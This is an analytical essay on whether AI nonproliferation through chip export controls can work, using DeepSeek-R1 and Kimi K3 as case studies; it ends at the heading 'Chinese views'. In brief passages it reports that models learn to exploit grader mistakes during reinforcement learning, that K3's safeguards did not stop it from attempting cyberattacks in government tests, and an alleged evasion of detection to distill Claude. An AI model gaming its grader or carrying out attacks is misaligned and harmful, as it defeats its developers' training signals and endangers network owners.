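# What the spread of frontier AI capabilities shows about the feasibility of AI nonproliferation

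## What AI nonproliferation tries to do, and why diffusion bears on it

AI nonproliferation is policy that aims to prevent or delay the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more states or to the public. The capabilities that worry governments include breaking into computer systems and helping to design pathogens. The name and much of the reasoning come from nuclear policy. Governments could not erase knowledge of how to build a bomb, but they could track uranium, and most proposals for AI would track computer chips instead. A few leading laboratories reach a new level of capability first, and others follow by doing their own research, copying, or downloading a published model. This spread is called diffusion, and its speed is the main evidence on whether nonproliferation can work.

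Some people conclude from that evidence that controls on chips are futile, others that they are working, others that they can only delay diffusion, and others that they must become broader and international. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use the same words for different goals.

### Models, compute and benchmarks

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train the model, the developer runs vast amounts of data through it and adjusts the weights a little at each step to improve the output. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Training OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP and about 25,000 Nvidia chips, according to *The AI Diffusion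 Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

The frontier at a given date is the highest capability that any released model has reached. Laboratories may have stronger unreleased models, but outsiders cannot test them, so published comparisons usually leave them out. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly defines frontier AI by what models can do rather than by a fixed amount of compute, so the boundary moves as the technology advances.

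People can use a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them and modify them.

People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, gives models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and records how many they solve. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds the closed model whose score an open model has matched and counts the months between the two releases, which is the capability lag. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. In longer simulated attacks on a computer network, it got only as far as a model from November 2025, a lag of nearly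 seven months. The capability gap is the difference in score between the best model and the best follower on a single date.

### Why chips are the usual point of control

A government that wants a say in who builds frontier models could try to control data, algorithms, skilled people or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the standard case for compute, based partly on its importance to AI development. The amount of compute that went into notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to early 2023, while the computing power a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, because larger training runs reliably produced better models.

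The rest of the case is practical. Large clusters are detectable. 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the data centres that house them need permits and power lines and are mostly visible in satellite images. Chips are excludable, since their holder can keep others from using them and two users cannot have the same processing time. They can also be counted, their speeds are known, and few firms make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could supply, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

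Algorithms are close to the opposite case. Anyone can copy a published method almost for free, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for controlling inputs, since it covers precursor chemicals as well as the weapons.

Sastry and colleagues also list weaknesses. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, some narrow but dangerous models need little compute, and a country under restrictions has a strong incentive to evade them or build its own supply chain. Nonproliferation faces a further problem because the chips have all of these convenient properties and the finished model has hardly any. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen. Controlling chips therefore gives a government some influence over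 who can train such a model or serve it to millions of users, but almost none over who can run a copy once the weights are public.

### Spread to a rival state and spread to the public

The debate often conflates two kinds of spread. One is spread to a rival state, which in practice means Chinese laboratories matching American ones, and the worry is military and economic advantage. The other is spread to the public, and the worry is that a criminal or terrorist group will download a dangerous model and strip out its safeguards.

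A regime can fail at one of these goals and succeed at the other. Suppose a Chinese laboratory reaches the frontier and keeps its model closed. The rival state then has the capability, but the laboratory can still monitor accounts and ban would-be hackers. Suppose instead that an American company publishes the weights of a model somewhat behind the frontier. Anyone can then obtain the model, including Chinese laboratories, but those laboratories would still need the chips to train its successor or to run it for a whole economy. CSIS judged in early 2025 that running models at scale was still a bottleneck for China.

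Publishing a model's weights is also permanent, whereas a rival that has caught up can fall behind again. AISI points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it, monitor how people use it or repair its safeguards after release.

American policy has mostly focused on rival states. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, perhaps the most ambitious US chip rule, required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted any model whose developer had published its weights. CSIS thought the exemption might push restricted countries towards open models.

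### Denial, delay and lead

"Stopping the spread" also has at least three meanings. The strictest is permanent denial, in which the other side never gets the capability. The second is delay, in which the other side gets it later and one's own side uses the time gained. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models this way, as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities circulate without safeguards. The third is keeping a relative lead, in which the other side eventually gets every capability, but one's own side has something better by then.

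Official US statements mix these goals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents its 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage, which is denial of chips rather than of AI itself. For AI, the stated goals are lead and delay. The US government has wanted to sustain American leadership while slowing China's development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Diffusion Rule aimed to keep a middle group of countries at least a generation behind the frontier.

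If a recipient gains a capability after a lag of six months, which is within the range that AISI measured, then permanent denial has failed, at least for that capability and that recipient. The same lag is consistent with a goal of delay, though how useful the delay is depends on what defenders can do in six months. Whether the controls caused the lag is a separate question.

If the goal is a relative lead, the same six-month lag leaves the question open, because a lag in months does not measure the gap in capability. If the frontier climbs ten points a year on some scale, a follower six months behind trails by about five points. If the frontier speeds up to twenty points a year, the same lag means about ten. Computing power matters too, because two countries with equally good models could still differ greatly in how many copies they can run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*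 (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned over 70%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

So "they caught up within six months" is a strong argument against anyone who promised denial, but a much weaker one against the aims US officials have stated.

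### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

Most of the evidence comes from American export controls on chips for China. Before 2022 these mostly targeted individual firms, such as Huawei. Since then BIS has also set technical limits that apply to all of China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the controls as covering chips first, then the tools for making chips, then the components of those tools. The entries below follow the Congressional Research Service's account up to August 2025.

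- October 2022: BIS restricted exports of advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips (400 gigabytes a second, down from 600) and which it could lawfully sell in China.
- October 2023: BIS changed its limits to cover a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, and so caught the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, a cut-down H100.
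- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on, and put 140 more Chinese and China-linked entities on its restricted list.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers and capped chip exports to the middle one. The Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the rule.
- Spring and summer 2025: BIS first required a licence for the H20 and then, in August, approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
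- January 2026: BIS replaced its presumption of denial for the stronger H200 with case-by-case review, and President Trump put a 25% tariff on such chips, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounts.
- November 2026: BIS extended the controls to rented computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) sets out the main trigger, remote access for Chinese entities to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 H100 chips, by a conversion that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* takes from TechCrunch. The same rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.
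- December 2026: Congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips, and the Match Act would restrict chipmaking tools from allied countries. Nvidia, meanwhile, had stopped selling the H200 to China, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

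The controls changed over time. In mid-2023 a Chinese developer could lawfully buy the H800, the chip that DeepSeek used for its language model, but a year later it could not. Any comparison of a model's release date with the controls therefore has to specify which version was in force while the developer was acquiring chips.

These controls are also unilateral. Washington negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms make essential equipment, but the policy was its own, and China, the target, never agreed to it. The Match Act would take this approach further. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reported that the bill, as introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions before the United States applied its own rules to their firms. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast,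 accept limits on themselves. US chip controls do not stop an American company from training whatever it likes at home and publishing the weights. They also give China reason to retaliate, which it has done by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets. Neither the success nor the failure of these controls would settle whether countries could agree on a regime or whether it would work.

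### What counts as evidence

Suppose that a Chinese model matches an American one after six months, and somebody offers this as proof that chip controls do not work. Whether it is evidence at all depends on what one would have expected to see if they did work. An observation counts for a view only if it was more likely under that view than under its rivals. For two views A and B and an observation E, Bayes' rule puts this as

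P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left side is the odds between the views after the observation, and the last term is the odds before it. The term in the middle does all the work. If a six-month lag had a 60% chance of turning up in a world where controls are futile and a 50% chance in a world where they help, that ratio is 1.2, and someone who began at even odds should move to about 55% for futility. (The percentages are invented, but many of the arguments over particular releases may well be about this weak.)

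Estimating these probabilities requires estimating what would have happened without controls. The effect of the controls is the lag with them minus the lag there would have been without them, and only the first can be measured. If Chinese developers would otherwise have trailed by two months, a six-month lag means that controls added four. If they would have trailed by six months anyway, controls added nothing. The effect could even be negative if scarcity forced them to become more efficient.

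There are several imperfect ways to estimate the other one. One can compare Chinese developers before and after October 2022, though much else changed in those years. One can also compare them with developers elsewhere who trail the frontier but are free to buy any chip they can afford, though the two groups differ in money and talent. A third way is to measure China's computing power directly. Epoch AI found that China's share of the world's AI computing power has fallen over time. Effective controls would cause such a decline, but so would American cloud companies outspending everyone else.

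Huawei's rise is a more informative case. By April 2026 it had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Epoch AI attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's official exports after the restrictions on the H20, so the controls plainly changed what Chinese customers bought. But China adopted its plan for a world-leading semiconductor industry in 2014, as the Congressional Research Service notes, eight years before the first country-wide limits on AI chips, so its chipmaking would have grown to some extent anyway. The existence of Chinese AI chips is therefore weak evidence for critics who say that controls backfire. They would have much better evidence if Chinese output were running well ahead of where the 2014 plan would have taken it by now.

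## DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, the two releases most argued over

People on every side of the argument over chip controls keep citing two Chinese releases, often with little attention to what the developers did and on which chips. DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, published a language model, V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, on 20 January 2025. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Both companies published their models' weights, and both R1 and K3 came close to the best American models of their day.

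### What DeepSeek reported spending

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia made to fit the 2022 export controls. The main stage of training took a little under two months. DeepSeek estimated the training cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 for each of 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour).

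DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model, so the cost of R1's training comes on top of V3's. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), peer-reviewed at *Nature*, reports using 512 H800s for 198 hours to train a prototype called R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself, plus 5,000 GPU-hours to make training data. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, this adds about $294,000.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
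|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | about 101,000 | about $202,000 |
| R1, making training data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, training | about 41,000 | about $82,000 |
| Total | about 2,935,000 | about $5,870,000 |

The famous $5.6 million is what it would have cost to rent the chips for DeepSeek-V3's final training run. DeepSeek wrote that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying a cluster. These omissions are probably large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most compute spending at AI laboratories goes to experiments, and that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

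Comparing one final run with another is fairer. Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, does this using Stanford's estimates of training compute costs, which are about $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. V3 still looks 14 to 34 times cheaper, but it came out after all three, 21 months after GPT-4, and methods had improved in the meantime. Taboga (2026) also notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that DeepSeek's costs are mostly self-reported and that later analyses raised doubts about them.

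One can at least check whether the reported chips could have done the reported work. A standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters on any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over the GPU-hours of the main stage, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. This is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, an ordinary rate for a large training run. The 2,048 chips were therefore enough, and the estimate gives no reason to suspect undeclared ones. It does not include what DeepSeek spent on failed attempts.

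### Where the savings came from

The largest saving is already visible in that estimate. In a conventional "dense" model every parameter works on every token, and a dense model of V3's size would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times as much. V3 is a mixture of experts. Much of the network consists of many small sub-networks, called experts, and for each token a routing step scores the experts and uses only the few that score highest. (Eighteenfold overstates the benefit, since a dense model of that size would probably perform better than V3.)

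A well-known problem with this design is that if the router keeps choosing the same experts, the rest learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Earlier developers added a penalty for uneven use, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small bias to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones.

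DeepSeek also uses compressed attention, which saves memory when people use the model. As a language model writes, it refers back to all the earlier text, and it normally stores a large set of numbers for each earlier token. V3 stores one short, compressed list per token instead. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that, with V3's settings, this cuts the memory per token about 43-fold. The saving matters a great deal for a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

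The remaining savings came from engineering. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than 16-bit ones and take up less memory. It also had chips exchange data while they were computing, which avoided most of the waiting. The H800's main handicap compared with the H100 was slower links between chips, so some of this work offset a weakness that US rules had created.

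### How R1 learned to reason, and how it compared with o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent model trained to reason by writing out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI did not publish the training method. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later and published its method.

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Reliable scores are often expensive, because people have to judge the attempts. DeepSeek used problems that a program can check, such as maths questions with a known result and coding tasks with a set of tests. At each training step R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The program rewarded correct results and the required layout, and the training procedure then compared each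 answer with the others in its group:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The usual alternative is to train a second large network to predict how well an answer should score. DeepSeek saved that computation by using the group's average instead. It also chose not to use neural networks to grade answers to the reasoning problems, because it had found that models learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

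R1-Zero's training took 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer and included more checking and backtracking, although DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of such behaviour. The answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on good answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam.

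All of R1's additional training took about 5% of the GPU-hours in the table, so adding the new ability took little extra compute once a developer had a strong base model.

Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its figure for o1, which it calls a speculative guess, is 4 × 10²⁵. The tenfold difference is uncertain because the guess for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that the later training used little compute, and OpenAI has confirmed neither. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was also older than V3, so some of the difference may reflect several months of general progress. Epoch AI also says that many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

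Prices differed by even more. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. But prices include profit margins, and OpenAI had the only product of its kind for a while. Since anyone could download R1 and sell access to it, no seller could charge far above the cost of renting the chips.

### The market reaction

Investors did little at first. DeepSeek had published the $5.576 million figure in December, and R1 had been out for several days before prices moved. Then, between the close on 24 January and the close on 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17.0%, an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%, and the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.0%. Taboga thinks investors took R1 as news about how many chips AI would need. If they therefore expected demand for AI chips to fall, they were wrong, at least for the next year and a half.

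The Nasdaq 100 fell 3.1% when K3 was released, almost the same as at R1's release, but this time the largest losses were at two other Chinese AI companies. Zhipu AI lost 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%, while Nvidia lost 4.6%. This suggests that investors saw K3 mainly as a new competitor. These falls cannot be attributed to the releases alone, because both releases came during an earnings season, and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran was also moving prices in July 2026.

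### Kimi K3's general standing

K3 is a mixture of experts like V3, but with about four times as many parameters. It has 2.8 trillion, of which about 104 billion are active on any token, and it uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model's new architecture, data and training methods together yield about 2.5 times as much from a given amount of compute as those of K2, the previous model. Several of the components came from DeepSeek. K3 uses DeepSeek's compressed attention in about a quarter of its layers and refines V3's method of spreading work evenly among the experts, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

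*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* points out that Moonshot disclosed neither K3's training data nor its methods at launch, so nobody outside the company could repeat the calculation made above for V3. As a rough guide, K3 needs 2.8 times as much compute per token as V3, so training it on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot may well have used more tokens.

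K3 scored just behind the leaders on general benchmarks. It got 57.1 points on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 59.9, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 58.9, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the next-best open-weight model, 51.1, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 was about twice its gap to Fable 5. Moonshot itself said that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users would notice the difference.

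K3 did better than that on some benchmarks, although Moonshot ran those tests itself. K3 scored 42.0% on SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, against 35.0% for Fable 5. But Moonshot says in a footnote that Fable 5 went into a fallback mode on 35% of those tasks, which may have lowered its score.

K3 was less of a bargain than R1 had been. Running the whole Artificial Analysis index cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compares, and it generated about twice as many tokens as the typical model on the same tests. Moonshot had built a model close to the frontier, but when demand rose after the launch, the company ran short of serving capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers for a time.

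### Kimi K3's hacking ability

A week after the launch, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results of joint tests of K3's cyber skills. K3 trailed the leading models by a much wider margin on these tests.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The early stages include reaching the faulty code and making it crash. At the last stage, the model can run any code on the target, which amounts to taking it over. K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but didn't reach the last stage on any task. The most capable US models reached it on an average of 20 tasks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

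The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17 and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest US models completed it in six and seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself once given initial access. Real networks are often harder to attack than this one, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

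Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports the same conclusion. K3 clearly outperformed GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in one of the suites, but K3 had no verified solutions on the hardest set.

These results probably overstate the advantage an ordinary attacker gets from using a US model. The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The tests were also preliminary, and K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone.

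It is unclear why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, caused the gap. This is plausible because a closed model that refuses to write exploits would produce few examples of them to train on. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking.

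Moonshot's next model suggests that filtering training data reduces a model's cyber ability but leaves most of it intact. The company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, with the weights to follow on 4 November. It had removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions. Most of the ability presumably remained because finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it.

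K3.1 Pro kept up with newer American models on at least some tests of general work. Moonshot reported that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Other Chinese developers' models were improving at cyber tasks. By late October, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists that result and an estimate that open-weight models were still six to seven months behind in cyber skills. K3's failure on all 41 tasks in July is therefore poor evidence that open-weight models in general cannot write serious exploits.

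### The allegations about K3's training

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3. He said Moonshot had used an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used other GB300 servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as quoted in The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which US rules keep from China.

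Kratsios did not publish the information behind these claims. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House account (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Moonshot had not responded publicly by the following day. Beijing had rejected similar accusations before, attributing China's progress to its own research, investment and international cooperation (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

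The claim that some distillation took place is believable. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, but he was not speaking specifically about K3.

Several people who follow the field closely doubt that distillation explains K3's quality. Some experts told reporters that K3 came out too soon after Fable 5 for distillation to be the explanation. This argument is strong for K3's main training, which would have had to begin well before the model's release, but weaker for the final stages, where a few weeks of another model's outputs could still help. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, argued in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively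 small degree", because Moonshot was solving the same problems as the leading American laboratories. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, also thought distillation was not the primary cause. His opinion deserves some weight because an OpenAI employee has little reason to play down copying by a Chinese competitor.

Moonshot's technical report, as summarised by genaiassembling, offers the sceptics some support. The company trained nine specialised models, covering general, agentic and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled them into K3. It also created 51.2 million sandboxes, small isolated computers in which a model can practise and be tested. A company that could get what it needed by copying Claude would have had less reason to build all this. But the description is Moonshot's own, and a developer can do this work and also copy another company's model.

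The allegation about chips matters more for judging export controls, but there is less public evidence to test it. Moonshot's launch notes mention Nvidia's H20s, but only for some of the testing. Lambert had heard that Chinese laboratories obtain a meaningful amount of training compute by getting around the controls, and said that outsiders can measure very little of this. If Moonshot owned GB300 servers, as alleged, somebody had probably broken the export rules to supply them. The alleged renting of servers in Thailand may have been lawful in July, because BIS did not extend its controls to rented computing power until November.

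### A new method and a larger model

According to Lambert, R1 came from a Chinese laboratory that switched to reasoning models faster than many American companies did, while K3 came from one that improved and enlarged what everyone already knew how to build.

OpenAI had recently shown that a model could learn to reason at length, and DeepSeek needed only about 147,000 GPU-hours to give V3 a similar ability. That run occupied 512 chips for less than two weeks, so a limit on chips could hardly have prevented it. Training V3 itself took far more compute, and DeepSeek had done that on chips sold through a gap in an early version of the export controls.

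Moonshot had no such shortcut, and its success depended much more on how much compute it could obtain. That makes K3 the more important case for chip controls, but also the harder one to interpret while the facts about its training chips are disputed. If Kratsios is right, K3 is largely evidence of how well the United States enforces its rules. If Moonshot used older or permitted chips, a company under those restrictions came within three index points of the best model in the world, and the case against the controls is considerably stronger.

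## The case that diffusion makes compute controls futile

R1 and K3 came so close to the best American models that many people concluded controls on computing power do not work. Their full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Followers match each new capability within months. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang objected that "open models are available anyhow", in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026).
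2. Better methods keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, so a limit on chips prevents less each year. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a set level halved every eight to nine months from 2012 to 2023.
3. Scarcity pushes followers to innovate and to build their own chips. Huang said that the controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to move faster, as Fortune (2025) reported.
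4. A delay of a few months is not worth the lost sales, the friction with allies and the slower progress at home. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that such policies would make America concede "the second largest market in the world for no good reason at all".
5. Governments should therefore give up on compute-based nonproliferation.

None of these people accepts the whole argument. Hampton describes efficiency as a possible way around chip bans, but thinks China is unlikely to leap ahead through better algorithms. Huang, the best-known critic of the controls, wants to keep some of them.

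### Huang's case for selling chips

Huang told a congressional panel in December 2026 that not every sale should be permitted and that America should get the best chips first and in the greatest numbers, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. Within those limits, he wants Nvidia to compete in China. If it cannot, he argues, Huawei would grow in a protected home market, and Chinese developers would write their software for Huawei's chips. As their open models spread abroad, foreign buyers would then choose the hardware that runs those models best. He compares this to 5G networks, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead.

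His most quoted remark, that export control "was a failure", dates from May 2025. *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) reported that he was criticising the AI Diffusion Rule and cited billions of dollars in lost American sales. He also said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, as *US gov AI chip export controls fail, says Nvidia chief* (Ma, 2025) reported in the state-owned China Daily. These are commercial measures of failure, and Nvidia could have lost half its Chinese market even if the controls had greatly slowed Chinese laboratories.

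Huang has separately told reporters that the restrictions haven't slowed China (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). His reason, he told Patel, is that China has ample electricity and can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Chinese factories can make 7-nanometre chips, which he considers roughly equal to the Nvidia chips that trained most of today's models. He also said that Anthropic trained Mythos on an ordinary amount of computing power, of a kind that is abundant in China.

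Patel thought Huang's position was inconsistent. If Huawei's chips were a full substitute, Nvidia's sales would add nothing to China's computing power, but it would be unclear why Chinese customers want Nvidia's chips so badly. If they want Nvidia's chips because they are better, selling them gives China more computing power. Huang replied that Nvidia's chips are better mainly because they are easier to program, then conceded that selling them would add computing power, saying "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thinks the commercial and strategic benefits of selling outweigh the drawbacks, which is compatible with the controls having some effect.

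The Chinese government has complicated Jensen Huang's case for selling chips to China. Washington licensed some sales of the H200 in 2026, but Nvidia disclosed in August that Beijing was restricting them, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). If Beijing turns away chips that Washington permits, it is unlikely to let Chinese companies become dependent on them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in January that China would build its own chip industry regardless of American sales, and that those sales would only help China in the meantime.

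### Sacks's case against regulating American models

David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, drew a different lesson from K3. He worried about American rules for American companies, especially bans on new data centres and a proposal that federal agencies approve models before release. The rest of the world, he wrote, "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* notes that five weeks earlier Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests.

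Sacks describes his own approach as "pro-export", so he does not champion chip controls either, but whether to limit chip exports is a separate question from whether to require safety tests for American models. Someone could accept everything he says about K3 and still want tighter limits on chips for China, since those would slow the competitor without restricting American developers. It is also possible to want Nvidia to sell freely and American models to have to pass a safety test.

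His two examples could also affect America's lead differently. A ban on data centres reduces the computing power available for training, so it could shrink the lead. A test before release mostly delays public access to a model that already exists. The developer may lose customers during the delay, but it can still use the model to build the next one, so the country need not lose its lead in capability.

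Huang used similar reasoning when he called for Anthropic to offer Mythos to everyone. Holding back a model is pointless if people can download an equivalent. But in July 2026 they could not, as K3's weak results in the AISI and CAISI hacking tests showed. Huang's claim was closer to the truth for general work than for hacking, the capability that had led Anthropic to restrict the model.

Nvidia has also campaigned on a third question, whether governments should restrict open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Nvidia and 24 other companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, signed an open letter against restricting such models too tightly.

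### Chinese views

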